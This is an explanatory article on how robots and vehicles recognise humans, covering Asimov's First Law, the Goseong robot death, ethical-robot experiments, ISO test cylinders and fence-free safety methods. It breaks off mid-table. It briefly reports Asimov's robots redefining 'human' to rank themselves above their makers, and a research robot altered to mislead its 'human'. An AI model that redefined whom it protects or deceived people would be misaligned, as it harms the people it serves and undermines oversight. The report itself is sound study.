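# How a machine recognises a human being, and why rules against harming humans depend on it

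## Why a rule against harming humans depends on recognising them

In machine safety, human recognition is the process by which a robot, vehicle, weapon or piece of software comes to treat something in its surroundings as a human being. It matters wherever people share a space with powerful machines, and wherever a rule forbids a machine to harm people. Such a rule covers only what the machine treats as human, so a robot that mistakes a person for a crate will protect that person only as well as it would protect a crate.

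The best-known rule against harming humans comes from fiction. In the 1942 short story "Runaround", the American writer Isaac Asimov set out three laws for robots. The First Law is: "A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction ...". The Second requires robots to obey human beings unless an order conflicts with the First, and the Third requires them to protect themselves unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. Asimov wanted a source of plots, and in one story his robots keep the law while counting only one group of people as human. Engineers have never had a working version. *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* (Singer, 2009) quotes Rodney Brooks of the robot maker iRobot on why his company's machines do not follow the laws: "I can't build Asimov's laws in them."

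Part of the difficulty is that the wording of the First Law hides the step of recognising a human. The first half of the law tells a machine not to injure any object x if x is human. The machine satisfies this instruction whenever the condition is false, whatever it does to x. But no machine can directly access whether x is human. It has only the output of its own program, so the rule it actually follows is not to injure x if the program labels x human. The two rules agree only to the extent that the labels are correct.

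A machine could largely avoid injuring people by never touching anything. But the second half of the law also forbids it to allow harm "through inaction", and to prevent that harm it has to pick out whom to rescue.

### From sensing to action

Six steps must all work for an automated forklift to stop for a person standing in a warehouse. The table follows one forklift, whose rule is never to drive into a human, and shows the steps failing one at a time.

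| Link | What the machine does | How the link breaks | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Turns light, heat or echoes into measurements | Glare blinds the camera | The program has no data about the person |
| Detection | Registers that something is there, without yet saying what | The program discards a faint outline as noise | The aisle counts as empty |
| Classification | Assigns the thing to a category such as person, vehicle or unknown | A crouching worker gets the label "pallet" | The forklift approaches to lift the pallet |
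| Tracking | Treats detections at successive moments as one thing with a speed and a path | Each new detection starts a new object | A walking person looks like a series of stationary ones |
| Prediction | Estimates where the thing will be next | The program assumes a straight path, and the person turns | The forklift steers into the place where the person now is |
| Action | Chooses and carries out a movement | The program orders a stop too late for the weight of the load | The forklift hits a person it had labelled correctly |

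In these rows, the program never selects a path that it predicts will hit something it has labelled human. An auditor who read only the rule and the program's own records would therefore find no breach. A real accident can involve several of these failures. Tracking and classification both failed before a test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

A death in South Korea shows the classification link in its simplest form. In November 2023, an industrial robot at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong crushed a robotics company's employee who had come to check its sensors. The Korea Times (2023), citing the Yonhap news agency, reported that the robot had apparently failed to tell the man from the boxes of peppers it was stacking. A police investigator quoted in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) said it was not an advanced AI robot but a machine that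 "simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets". According to an unnamed official in SunStar's *robot crushes worker to death*, the robot used its sensors to identify boxes, and the man had approached it holding one, which likely triggered it.

If that account is right, the robot appears to have had a category for boxes and none for people, so "mistook a man for a box" wrongly implies that it distinguished between the two. Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* reports that the police also said early evidence pointed to human error more than to a fault in the machine. This is compatible with the account, because a machine with no category for people can work exactly as its makers intended and still kill someone who steps into its reach.

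### Misses and false alarms

A machine that does have such a category can make two kinds of error, misses and false alarms, which engineers call false negatives and false positives.

| | The machine treats it as human | The machine does not treat it as human |
|---|---|---|
| **It is a human** | Correct: the rule protects the person | **Miss**: the rule never applies, and the person may be hurt |
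| **It is not a human** | **False alarm**: the machine stops or swerves for a thing | Correct: the work goes on |

The two errors trade off because most classifiers return a score, and a designer has to choose the threshold above which the machine treats an object as human. People usually score higher than things, but the ranges overlap. A worker bent double behind a trolley may score the same as a coat on a hook.

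Suppose the forklift meets 1,000 objects in a shift, 20 of them people (the figures are invented). At a threshold of 0.5, it recognises 18 of the people and also stops for 10 things. If the designer lowers the threshold to 0.2, it stops for all 20 people, but also for 150 coats, sacks and trolleys, so nearly nine in ten stops are unnecessary. Better sensors or a better classifier can reduce both errors at once, because they make the scores for people and things overlap less. With the same equipment, the designer can reduce one error only by increasing the other.

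Failing to recognise a human can kill someone, while mistaking an object for a human usually wastes time, although a vehicle that brakes hard for a shadow can cause a crash. Read literally, the First Law allows any number of these false alarms as long as nobody comes to harm. A robot that treated every object as human and never moved near any of them would injure nobody but would be useless.

### Heat in place of a human being

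In 2009 Robin Murphy, who works on rescue robots, and David Woods, who studies how people work with automation, published an article that called the First Law moot. They argued that robots cannot infallibly recognise humans, work out what they intend or reliably interpret a scene. As evidence, they noted that commercial face-recognition packages of the day gave disappointing results in practice even when the subject stood still in a fixed position. Many robots that supposedly recognised people relied on indirect cues such as heat and motion, which worked only in constrained settings. They also argued that a robot cannot determine whether the world represented in its program matches the world it is in.

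From about 2012, neural networks trained on large sets of labelled images displaced most of the computer vision methods that Murphy and Woods had reviewed. In 2026 person detection is common. Many cars brake automatically for pedestrians, household cameras report that a person is at the door, and driverless taxis carry passengers through city traffic. These detectors still miss people, especially in the dark, behind obstacles or in unusual postures.

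So the argument today depends on the word "infallibly", which sets a very high standard. Human drivers misjudge what they see too, but nobody concludes that this frees them from the duty not to run people over. The objection still holds against the First Law as Asimov worded it, which allows for no error, but not against an engineering requirement that states how often a machine may fail to recognise a person.

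In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a blog post announcing the article, Murphy recalled a researcher who told the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people. The robot was in fact avoiding sources of heat, and it avoided people because they are warm.

Warmth here is a proxy for being human, a sign that a machine can measure. Shape and movement are other proxies. How well a proxy works depends on the surroundings as much as on the sensor. In a cold store where people are the only warm things, a heat-avoiding robot would treat nearly everyone correctly, and in a demonstration there it would appear to obey the First Law. In a boiler room, the same robot following the same rule would also avoid hot pipes, because people are no longer the only warm things. A worker in thick insulating clothes might give off too little heat for the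 robot to detect.

Modern detectors have the same problem. A neural network finds its own proxies in its training data, the examples from which it learned its categories, and nobody writes them down. The researcher in Murphy's story could at least have named the sign the robot relied on.

### Robots that rescue other robots

A few laboratories have built robots that act on a version of the First Law. The best-known work comes from Alan Winfield's group in Bristol. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. The arena contained a virtual "hole" 60 centimetres square, which the software treated as dangerous. One robot, A (for Asimov), had to reach a goal without entering it. A second, H, stood in for a human and drove straight towards the hole, which its sensors could not detect.

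Robot A's control system included what the team calls a consequence engine, a simulator that runs alongside the ordinary controller. Every half second it took the current positions and headings of both robots, tried out about 30 possible next moves and simulated the following ten seconds for each. The program then scored the danger to each robot. In the paper's simplified example, 0 means safe, 4 a low-speed collision and 10 a fall into the hole:

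| Move by A | Danger to A | Danger to the "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

Under the rule, if the human is equally safe whatever A does, A takes a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise, as here, A takes the move least dangerous for the human, which is ahead right, into H's path. In the arena, this triggered H's obstacle avoidance and turned H away from the hole. A succeeded in every run.

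The team then added a second "human", H2, at the same distance from the hole. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield's own account for general readers, reports that in 33 runs A rescued one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. In the failures, A set off towards one robot, recalculated, turned towards the other and ran out of time. A made a new choice every half second, and each choice followed the rule. The system could see both "humans", but it failed at the last link, action.

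A did not have to work out which robot was the human, because the researchers had decided beforehand that it was H. H wore a yellow hat with reflective spheres, and an overhead motion-capture system called Vicon identified each robot by its spheres and supplied its position to the program. The researchers had also programmed the hole into the model, so A could not respond to a change in its surroundings. A itself sensed only nearby obstacles, using infra-red, to avoid collisions.

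Ordinary obstacle avoidance, which requires no concept of a human, kept the robot from injuring anyone. To follow the First Law's other requirement, rescuing humans from harm, the robot needed that concept, and the experimenters supplied it.

A later version kept the arrangement. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used two NAO humanoids, a blue rescuer and a red "human", both with reflective beads on a helmet. The rescuer's program contained four assumptions about the human: it walks in a straight line to its goal, it is less safe the closer it comes to the dangerous spot, it stops within half a metre of the rescuer, and it prefers robots to follow its orders. For each possible action the program predicted how far from danger the human would end up, a distance d, and turned it into a safety level:

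safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

At 0.75 or below, this number alone decided how the action scored. Above 0.75, the score also depended on the rescuer's own safety and any order it had received. With d in metres, the threshold is about 36 centimetres from the dangerous spot. The formula measures d for whatever object the experimenters have entered as the human and doesn't test whether that object is human. The two tables that marked the goals in the arena also carried reflective beads, so if someone had entered a table as the human, the formula would have computed the table's safety.

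In a student project, *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017) placed a robot and humans on a 15-by-15 grid with patches of lava. The program defined a human as any agent in its "Human" class, so recognition could not fail. The robot still faced a trade-off between errors when predicting danger, which it inferred from the human's direction and distance from the lava. With a short warning distance it risked acting too late, and with a long one it blocked humans who were heading for a safe square. A human on a zigzag path could reach the lava without ever having faced it. Alvarez and colleagues conclude that a robot that can only estimate what people will do can offer probable success, but that the First Law as written requires more.

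None of these experiments could produce a miss or a false alarm, as defined in the four-cell table, because none required the machine to tell a human from anything else. Their results concern what a robot can do once it has been told what is human. They did not test whether A could find a person without a hat, or ignore a hat on a trolley. The danger scores would also not reveal the harm caused by a miss. If the "human" column were removed from the scores above, the rule would send A left or leave it standing still, with a perfect score of 0.

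Winfield told the electronics magazine Elektor that going further would most likely require "all sorts of advances in sensing". In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025), he writes that there are still no ethical robots in real-world use and that he expects none for some years.

### The duty of those who deploy the machine

Murphy and Woods's bigger objection to the First Law was that it makes the robot responsible for safety in all its dealings with people. They pointed out that courts treat a robot as a product, and that after an accident the people affected look for whoever set it up wrongly or failed to stop it. They therefore rewrote the law to apply to people, so that nobody may deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machine meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.

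Builders of ethical robots have also concluded that responsibility must always lie with human beings. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) argue this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, where they changed one line of a helpful robot's code so that it sought the worst outcome for the "human" instead of the best. The robot then began pointing the human to the wrong answer in a simple game.

This settles who is responsible when a machine fails to recognise a person, but it does little to prevent the failure. Some deployers can keep people away from the machine altogether, so that it need not perceive anybody. They cannot do this where the work requires people to be close by, as it did for the man who came to check the sensors in Goseong. A supervisor cannot replace the machine's own perception either, because the machine acts too quickly. Winfield's robot compared some 30 moves every half second.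 If the program has not registered a person by the time it selects a move, the deployer's good intentions cannot affect that move.

Murphy and Woods's own second law depends even more clearly on recognising humans. It requires a robot to respond to humans as their roles warrant, so a hospital robot, for example, would treat a nurse and a visitor differently. Recognising roles is harder than telling a person from a pillar, and Murphy and Woods acknowledged that it would take significant research into how robots perceive people and their roles.

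To meet the duty, a deployer has to specify which people the machine must detect, at what distance and in what light, and how many misses are tolerable. Without that specification, the deployer cannot show that the system meets any standard.

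## Deciding what the machine shall count as human

A deployer who specifies which people a machine must detect decides both whom the rule ought to protect, which is a moral and legal matter, and which measurable description will stand in for those people. For example, the deployer might decide to protect "anyone who enters the loading bay" and have a sensor check for "anything warm and taller than 1.2 metres".

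The distinction matters because better equipment can correct only some of the mistakes. Suppose 200 people enter the loading bay each day, 10 of them children shorter than 1.2 metres (the figures are invented). If the program correctly labels nine in ten of the other 190, the rule protects 171 people. Perfect sensors would raise that to 190, but the 10 children would still go unprotected because the program would correctly measure them as too short to fit the description. A test that compared the program's labels with the written description would find no misses.

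The robot in Goseong, which apparently had no category for people at all, may be an extreme case.

### Four definitions from Asimov

In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, the Australian consultant Roger Clarke (1993) treated Asimov's stories as a thought experiment about the consequences of a design. He pointed out that a designer could manipulate a robot's behaviour by choosing which of several subtly different descriptions of a human being to give it, based for example on skin colour, height or accent. Asimov had written about both height and accent.

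In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the people of the planet Solaria build robots that obey the Three Laws but count only those who speak with a Solarian accent as human. These robots can attack visitors from other worlds without breaking their laws, and sharper hearing would only make them better at picking out foreigners. The Solarians chose to protect too few people, and they also chose an unreliable sign of who is Solarian, since a Solarian baby does not have the accent and a foreigner could learn it.

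In *Lucky Starr and the Rings of Saturn* (1958), a robot's definition of a human changes while it is in use. The people of Sirius have bred themselves to be uniformly tall and alike. A Sirian orders his robot to kill Bigman Jones, a much shorter visitor, and persuades it that Jones is not human. The robot nearly kills him. If everyone it had met before was tall, the claim would have fitted its experience, and a classifier trained on a single population could make the same mistake. The story also shows that a deployer must decide who may change a machine's definition after delivery.

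The manufacturer in "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) wants a robot that can tell whose orders deserve obedience. Two of its robots, George Nine and George Ten, decide that a robot should obey an educated, principled and rational person before one who is none of these things, and that skin colour, disability and other bodily differences should not count. Both principles are defensible, but the Georges are themselves educated, principled and rational, and they differ from people only in their bodies. They conclude that they are human in the sense that matters to the laws, and superior to their makers. They reach this conclusion by treating a test of whose orders to follow as a test of who is human, and because they have ruled out bodily differences, they have no grounds for excluding themselves.

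Two other robots, in *Robots and Empire*, reason that narrow definitions of a human being can only lead to "measureless destruction" and settle on "all members of the species, Homo sapiens". This definition includes the foreigner and the short man and excludes robots. It may fail, though, if humans change enough. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), the Solarians have altered their genes so much that they are a separate species, and a strict species test would no longer protect them.

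A single coherent fictional example is enough to show that a machine can obey a rule against harming humans perfectly and still kill people whom its designers left out of the definition of "human". Fiction is not evidence of how often designers write bad definitions.

### Who controls the definition

Whoever writes the definition of "human" controls what the rule does. Clarke made this point by quoting a line from *Robots and Empire* in which the laws "might be whatever those who design robots define them to be". He contrasted the laws, which as written favour nobody, not even the robot's owner, with ordinary information technology, which an organisation shapes for its own benefit. The definition can bring back that favouritism even if the wording of the laws stays the same.

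The robots in the novel then ask whether, if people can modify the laws through definitions, robots might do so too. Clarke reads the stories as showing that robots come to count both themselves and people as human, and eventually count only themselves as human.

He also warned that a machine's values are mostly implicit and scattered through the system, which makes them hard to replace. The warning applies fairly strongly to neural networks, although he was not writing about them. Much of a network's definition of a person lies in the choice of training images and in the instructions given to the people who labelled them. If the labellers were told to skip anyone sitting in a vehicle, an auditor could read the whole program without finding a line to correct.

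### Seven cases for three kinds of definition

A definition of "human" can rest on species, appearance or function. A species definition covers members of Homo sapiens. An appearance definition covers anything with the shape and size of a person, and a function definition covers anything that does what people do, such as speak, reason or act on purpose. The table shows how each definition applies to seven cases.

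| Case | Species | Appearance | Function | What the rule should require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | Human | Human only if the definition allows small bodies | Not human | Full protection |
| Unconscious adult | Human | Human if the definition allows a lying posture | Not human | Full protection, and help |
| Corpse | Unclear unless the definition adds "living" | Human | Not human | Careful handling, but only after somebody has established death |
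| Severed limb | Human tissue, but not a human being | Partly human | Not human | Careful handling, and a search for the injured person |
| Person inside a machine | Human | Not human, because the machine hides the body | Unclear, because the machine may seem to act on purpose | Full protection, so the machine counts as occupied |
| Lifelike robot | Not human | Human | Human, if it converses well enough | No protection as a human, once somebody has established what it is |
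| Mannequin | Not human | Human | Not human | No protection as a human, though an unnecessary stop does little harm |

Function is the worst test of who is human, because using it would exclude infants and unconscious adults, who are the least able to get out of a machine's way, and include lifelike robots. In Asimov's "Evidence" (1946), a robot passes as a man and stands for public office. His opponent cannot expose him by his behaviour, because the Three Laws make any robot act much as a good human being would. Function is still useful as evidence that a person is present. A machine that hears a voice from under rubble has good reason to assume someone is there, though silence is no reason to treat the rubble as empty.

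Most errors of a definition based on appearance are false alarms, as with the mannequin. The more dangerous errors are the people it misses because their shape is hidden, such as an excavator driver in a closed cab or somebody asleep under a tarpaulin. Asimov's *The Naked Sun* (1957) raises the extreme case of an armed spaceship that treats every other ship as uncrewed.

Defining humans by species comes closest to what the rule should require, provided that the definition specifies a whole, living being and not a piece of tissue. People disagree about how the definition applies at the beginning and end of life. A laboratory robot that handles embryos would need an answer to those disputes, but a forklift would not. A species definition also leaves animals unprotected, which Clarke criticised in Asimov's laws, but a deployer can protect a guide dog with a second rule without calling it human.

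No sensor can detect species from across a loading bay. A DNA test needs a sample and takes time, and a severed limb would pass it. "Any living human being" is a good definition of whom the rule should protect, but the machine has to work from appearance and other proxies. A designer who writes down this definition and the proxies separately can list in advance the cases where they give different results, starting with the driver in the cab.

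### Prostheses

Artificial body parts make all three definitions harder to apply. Clarke listed artificial limbs, pacemakers, dialysis machines and artificial lungs, and asked whether the distinction between human and robot gradually blurs as people acquire more of them. Conversely, a robot becomes steadily more human in Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976). Clarke took the story to show that one can defend the claim that fitting people with prostheses inevitably leads to robots becoming more human.

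That argument is strong against a definition based on what a body is made of, because no percentage of living tissue marks the boundary. It is weaker against the definition "any living human being". A woman with two artificial legs and a pacemaker is still a living human being, and nobody has to measure how much of her original body remains to know that. Replacing an entire brain would make even this definition hard to apply, but no deployer faces that case today.

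Prostheses can make people harder for a machine to detect. An artificial leg, for example, may be colder and thinner than a natural one, so a machine that relies on warmth or shape is more likely to miss its wearer, even if the machine's definition of whom to protect is sound.

### Why a corpse may deserve care

Injuring somebody means making a living body worse off, through pain, lost abilities or death. None of this can happen to a corpse, so a machine can damage a corpse but cannot injure it. The machine still has reasons to take care, because the dead person may have left wishes about their body, damage to it would distress the family, many legal systems punish the mistreatment of corpses, and investigators may need the scene undisturbed. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can harm the dead, but most of these reasons hold either way.

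A designer can protect human remains with a separate, weaker rule that forbids the machine to damage them unless a living person's safety requires it. For a rescue robot, this ranking could decide whether somebody lives. Winfield's robot A often saved neither of two "humans" because it switched from one to the other. A robot that counted corpses as human could lose time in the same way by switching between a body and a survivor.

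The weaker rule has its own risk, because a machine that mistakes an injured person for dead would withdraw protection when they need it. Breathing and other signs of life can be too faint for a sensor to detect. In the table, careful handling alone is therefore sufficient only after somebody has established death.

### A person as two cylinders

Standards committees usually set these arguments aside and define a person by an object that the machine must detect. ISO 3691-4, the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks such as automated forklifts, takes this approach. According to *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026), the standard's 2023 edition describes two cylinders, one for a lying person and one for a standing person. Both are dark, reflecting only 2 to 6 per cent of the light that falls on them.

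The familiar sizes come from an older European standard, EN 1525. Its lying cylinder was 200 millimetres in diameter and 600 long, and its upright one was 70 millimetres in diameter and 400 high. *Automated Guided Vehicle Bumper Test Method Development* (Norcross, Bostelman and Falco, 2015) gives the same sizes for the American standard B56.5. The European version of ISO 3691-4 superseded EN 1525 in 2020, according to the Slovenian standards institute (SIST, 2020). It still has a lying and an upright cylinder, but their sizes may have changed, so anyone who runs the test should take the measurements from the edition in force.

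Norcross and colleagues assumed that the upright cylinder, 7 centimetres thick and 40 centimetres high, represented a lower leg and that the lying one represented a torso or upper leg, although neither standard said so explicitly. The standards body ASTM (2022) likewise describes the B56.5 pieces as a horizontal torso and a standing leg, both in flat black as the worst case.

This makes sense for a laser scanner, which sends out light and registers whatever reflects enough of it back. If a scanner reliably detects a thin, dark cylinder, it should also detect a thicker and brighter leg in the same place. The cylinder sets a lower limit on what the scanner must detect, so it does not have to look human. Testing with a cylinder also avoids the worst mistakes of a function definition, because an unconscious adult on the floor reflects as much light as a conscious one would.

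However, brighter surfaces are not always easier to detect. Memmesheimer and colleagues report that IEC 61496-3, a standard for protective laser devices, requires test pieces in three coverings. One is black and reflects 1.8 per cent of the light, like black corduroy trousers. Another is white, and the third is retro-reflective, meaning it reflects light back to the receiver and can even focus it there.

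### The people a cylinder represents badly

A lower limit protects only people who exceed it. A newborn baby is about 50 centimetres long and much narrower than the lying cylinder, and a toddler's lower leg is shorter than the upright one. An adult lying beside the truck's path with one arm stretched across it puts only that arm in front of the sensor. The metal tube inside an artificial leg can be less than half as thick as the upright cylinder. A wheelchair user has wheels and a footrest where the test has a leg, and somebody leaning down from a shelf may have no part of their body at the height the scanner covers. The truck may well stop for all of these people, but passing the cylinder test is no evidence that it will.

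The cylinder also stands in for how much force a body can bear. EN 1525 allowed a truck's bumper to press on the lying cylinder with up to 750 newtons before the bumper triggered a stop, and on the upright one with up to 250. The American standard allowed 134. Norcross and colleagues compared these limits with German injury criteria, which put the highest tolerable clamping force at 210 newtons for the trunk and 140 for the lower leg. Many experts considered the German figures too cautious, but the European limit for the trunk, 750 newtons, was more than three times as high. Neither bumper standard indicated that its figures came from research on the human body.

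### When a cylinder must not count as human

The lower-limit argument fails for a camera system that classifies people by their shape, because such a system should ignore a cylinder. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) covers warning systems for construction and farm machines and defines person detection as telling persons from objects by their form. The tester puts a cylinder 40 to 50 centimetres across and 80 to 100 centimetres high in at least ten positions, with and without the colour of a high-visibility vest in each. The system fails if it classifies the cylinder as a person even once.

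A test for surround-view camera systems, reproduced on the Czech site nlfnorm.cz, uses a cylinder of similar width (400 millimetres) but 1,600 millimetres high. This cylinder does represent a person, and the tester marks a mock head and feet on it so that the operator can recognise it on the monitor.

A scanner on a driverless truck works correctly if it stops for the DGUV cylinder, but a camera system that mistook the same cylinder for a person would fail its certification. Both tests are right for their kind of sensor, so a deployer who replaces a scanner with a camera has to replace the test body as well.

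The American B56.5 committee has considered adding a test piece in human form, according to Bostelman, Hong and Eastman in *Safety and Performance Standard Developments for Automated Guided Vehicles*. Such a piece would resemble a person more closely than the cylinder does, but the committee would still have to decide what kind of person it should represent. Recent tests mostly use adults or adult-sized dummies. The University of Lincoln's *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure v1.2* (2025) specifies a standing dummy 1.6 to 1.8 metres tall, along with adult volunteers in varied clothing, some carrying a tray or a box. DGUV Test requires a person between 1.50 and 1.90 metres tall, who stands or kneels but does not lie down.

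This may be reasonable for a workplace, where an employer controls who comes in. ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023) does not cover trucks intended for public zones, so its cylinders did not have to represent toddlers. Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that industrial tests of this kind are designed for healthy working adults who have been instructed in the risks, and cover harm to only one person at a time. Their project evaluated robots in a park, a pedestrian underpass and a public library between 2023 and 2025, and its safety experts had to adapt the industrial procedures.

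The same gap appears if a wholesaler lets shoppers into its warehouse. The truck, its sensors and its certificate stay the same, but the people in the aisles now include children, and the test was designed around adult workers.

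## Protecting people without having to recognise them

A machine can protect people without a definition of a human if it stops for everything in its way, or if it moves too gently to injure whatever it touches. Factories used such designs long before cameras could pick out a person, and they still do. Each design relies on an assumption about where people are, how much force their bodies can bear or what they are wearing, and it does not protect people for whom that assumption is wrong.

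### Fences and light curtains

A fence around a robot keeps everyone out, whatever they look like. Where workers have to reach in to load parts, the builder can leave an opening and put a light curtain, a row of parallel light beams, across it. The robot stops when anything interrupts a beam, whether it is a wheelchair user, a toddler or a trolley.

The curtain has to stand far enough away for the robot to stop before a person reaches it. The international standard ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance S, which *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies to a humanoid:

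S = K × T + C

K is the assumed speed of approach, which the standard sets at 1,600 millimetres per second for a person walking and 2,000 for a reaching hand or arm. T is the time the whole system takes to stop. C allows for how far a hand can pass between the beams before it interrupts one. It equals 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the width in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. If d is 30 and the system takes half a second to stop, a curtain that guards against people walking in must stand at least 928 millimetres from the robot (1,600 × 0.5 + 128).

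The formula applies whatever interrupts the beam. But it assumes that people walk, so someone who runs or falls through the opening may reach the robot before it stops. It also assumes that everyone starts outside. Once a maintenance worker has stepped past the curtain, the beams are clear again, and a colleague who restarts the robot may set it moving towards someone no sensor is monitoring. ISO 10218-2:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robot cells, has separate clauses on preventing people from getting trapped inside and on unexpected restarts, as the contents list in BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025) shows. The man killed in Goseong had come to check the robot's sensors, so a fence would have saved him only if opening its gate had also stopped the robot.

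The calculation becomes less certain when the robot can walk. An engineer can measure how long a fixed arm takes to stop, but a humanoid's stopping time depends on how it keeps its balance and where it is in its stride. The robot can also walk towards the curtain while a person approaches from the other side. The humanoid study therefore restricted the robot's route and speed and used the longest stopping time it had measured, but it does not present the resulting distance as certified.

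### Limits on force and speed

A robot can also work without a fence if a collision with it does no harm. Engineers call this power and force limiting. It needs no sensor to detect people at a distance, because the robot stops when it meets resistance.

The standard treats pushing a person differently from clamping them against a table, because a clamped person cannot move away. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the limits cover both force, which matters most for broad contact with a padded arm, and pressure, which matters most for sharp edges. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition gives limit values for 29 regions of the body and requires whoever installs the robot to measure the forces and pressures of contact. The annex containing these values is informative,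 meaning it offers non-binding guidance.

A limit on force also sets a limit on speed. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the quantities involved. In a collision, the struck body part compresses like a spring of stiffness k, and by the time the force has reached F it has absorbed an energy of F²/2k. Setting this equal to the energy of the collision, ½mv², gives the highest permissible speed:

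v = F / √(k × m), where 1/m = 1/(mass of the robot) + 1/(mass of the body part)

Both masses are effective masses, which count only the mass of the robot or the body that takes part in the collision. In an invented example, a 10-kilogram robot may strike a 40-kilogram torso with at most 200 newtons, and the torso has a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre. The combined mass m is then 8 kilograms, and the robot may move at up to 0.5 metres per second. A 200-kilogram robot would have to stay below about 0.24 metres per second.

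This method protects people whom no camera would recognise, including someone asleep under a tarpaulin. But it assumes that the robot is blunt and that the person's body is as robust as the limits allow for. BSI's edition describes the people in an industrial workplace as working adults, so the limits offer no assurance for a toddler or a person with brittle bones. Clara Vu, then chief technology officer of the safety company Veo Robotics, pointed out in The Robot Report that such a robot stops only after it hits something. This confines the method to small, slow and light machines, and even a light robot is dangerous if it carries something sharp. Vu's company sold an alternative, but the formula supports her point about weight.

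Price is another obstacle. Collaborative robots, which usually rely on these limits, cost 50 to over 100 per cent more than ordinary industrial robots, according to *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario*. The paper recommends keeping an ordinary robot and adding safety equipment around it.

### Tags

One such addition is a tag that every worker wears and that reports its position to the robot. The robot then has to recognise a radio signal, which is much easier than recognising a person. The yellow hat with reflective spheres in Winfield's experiment served the same purpose.

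A tag protects people only if they are wearing it and it works. The system misses a visitor who never received a tag and a worker whose tag has a dead battery. If a worker hangs up a jacket with the tag in its pocket, the robot will keep clear of the jacket and may hit its owner. An employer can link the tags to the gate so that nobody enters without one, but much of the protection then comes from the fence. Adding cameras to the location system, as the *Vision and RTLS* study does, could help detect visitors without tags.

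A deployer can also tag the machines. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) mentions driverless vehicles that carry a printed code or transmit their position. If the robot treats everything without a tag as a possible person, a lost tag makes it stop needlessly for a vehicle, whereas a system that tags people can leave someone unprotected when a tag is lost.

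### Default to human

Veo Robotics built its FreeMove system on the principle that anything unidentified might be a person, much as the law of war presumes that someone of doubtful status is a civilian. Vu's article explains how it worked. Sensors around the edge of a robot cell sent out infrared light and measured how long it took to return, which gave the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. From these distances, the program assigned every part of the cell to one of three states:

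| State | What the sensors measure | How the robot treats the space |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | A surface farther away, behind the space | As free |
| Occupied | A surface within the space | As a person, if the object is large enough to contain one and nobody has labelled it as a workpiece |
| Unknown | No returning light, or an obstacle in front | As occupied |

The third state, unknown, is necessary because a space can be occupied even when the sensor gets no measurement from it. A worker's dark jeans, for example, can reflect too little infrared light to give a usable signal. A program with only two states, empty and occupied, could record the worker's legs as empty space. FreeMove marked a space as empty only when it had positive evidence, such as a measurement of the wall behind it. If the jeans returned no usable signal and blocked the view of the wall, FreeMove marked the space they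 filled as unknown, and the robot kept away from it.

Areas hidden from the sensors posed the same problem. A robot arm swinging a car door through a cell blocks the sensors' view of the space behind it, where a worker could be reaching in. FreeMove treated that space as occupied until a sensor had a clear view of it again.

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), who had no product to sell, had met this difficulty earlier. *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues, 2012) describes how they extended a system that tracked people with laser scanners so that it also monitored the areas the scanners could not reach. Joe Falco, an engineer at NIST, told Tech Briefs that one worker can hide another standing close by, and that the safety standards leave the choice of sensor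 to whoever installs the robot.

Vu wrote that the approach ensures that the system "never has the chance to fail to recognize a human". This vendor's claim goes a little too far, because the system could still miss a person in at least two ways. Somebody labels certain objects as workpieces during installation, and if one of these is a car body, the system may treat a worker who climbs inside as part of the car. The program also relies on the sensors to determine that a space is empty, so a stray reflection that looked like the wall behind could hide a person. Veo tried to prevent such errors by using two imagers to observe the same scene and comparing their output pixel by pixel. Still, these failures are rarer and easier to list in advance than the ways a camera program can fail to recognise a person.

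Symbotic, which makes robotic warehouse systems, bought substantially all of Veo's assets for 8.7 million dollars in July 2024 and announced that it would build FreeMove into its own products (Symbotic, 2024). *Symbotic acquires Veo Robotics for $8.7M* (Crowe, 2024) reports that Veo had raised 57 million dollars from investors, and that Vu and two other senior figures moved to Symbotic to continue the work. The low price is poor evidence against the method, since companies with sound technology also run out of customers. In the method's favour, Symbotic stated that the testing body TÜV Rheinland had certified FreeMove to performance level d, the second highest of five grades for the reliability of safety controls. That grade concerns faults in the control system, so it would not show whether an installer had labelled the wrong object as a workpiece.

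### The protective separation distance

A robot that stops for every possible person needs to know how close is too close. The answer is the protective separation distance, the smallest gap from which the robot can still come to rest before a person reaches it. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set out the formula in 2016, and Himmelsbach and colleagues reproduce it:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

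In the table's example, a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
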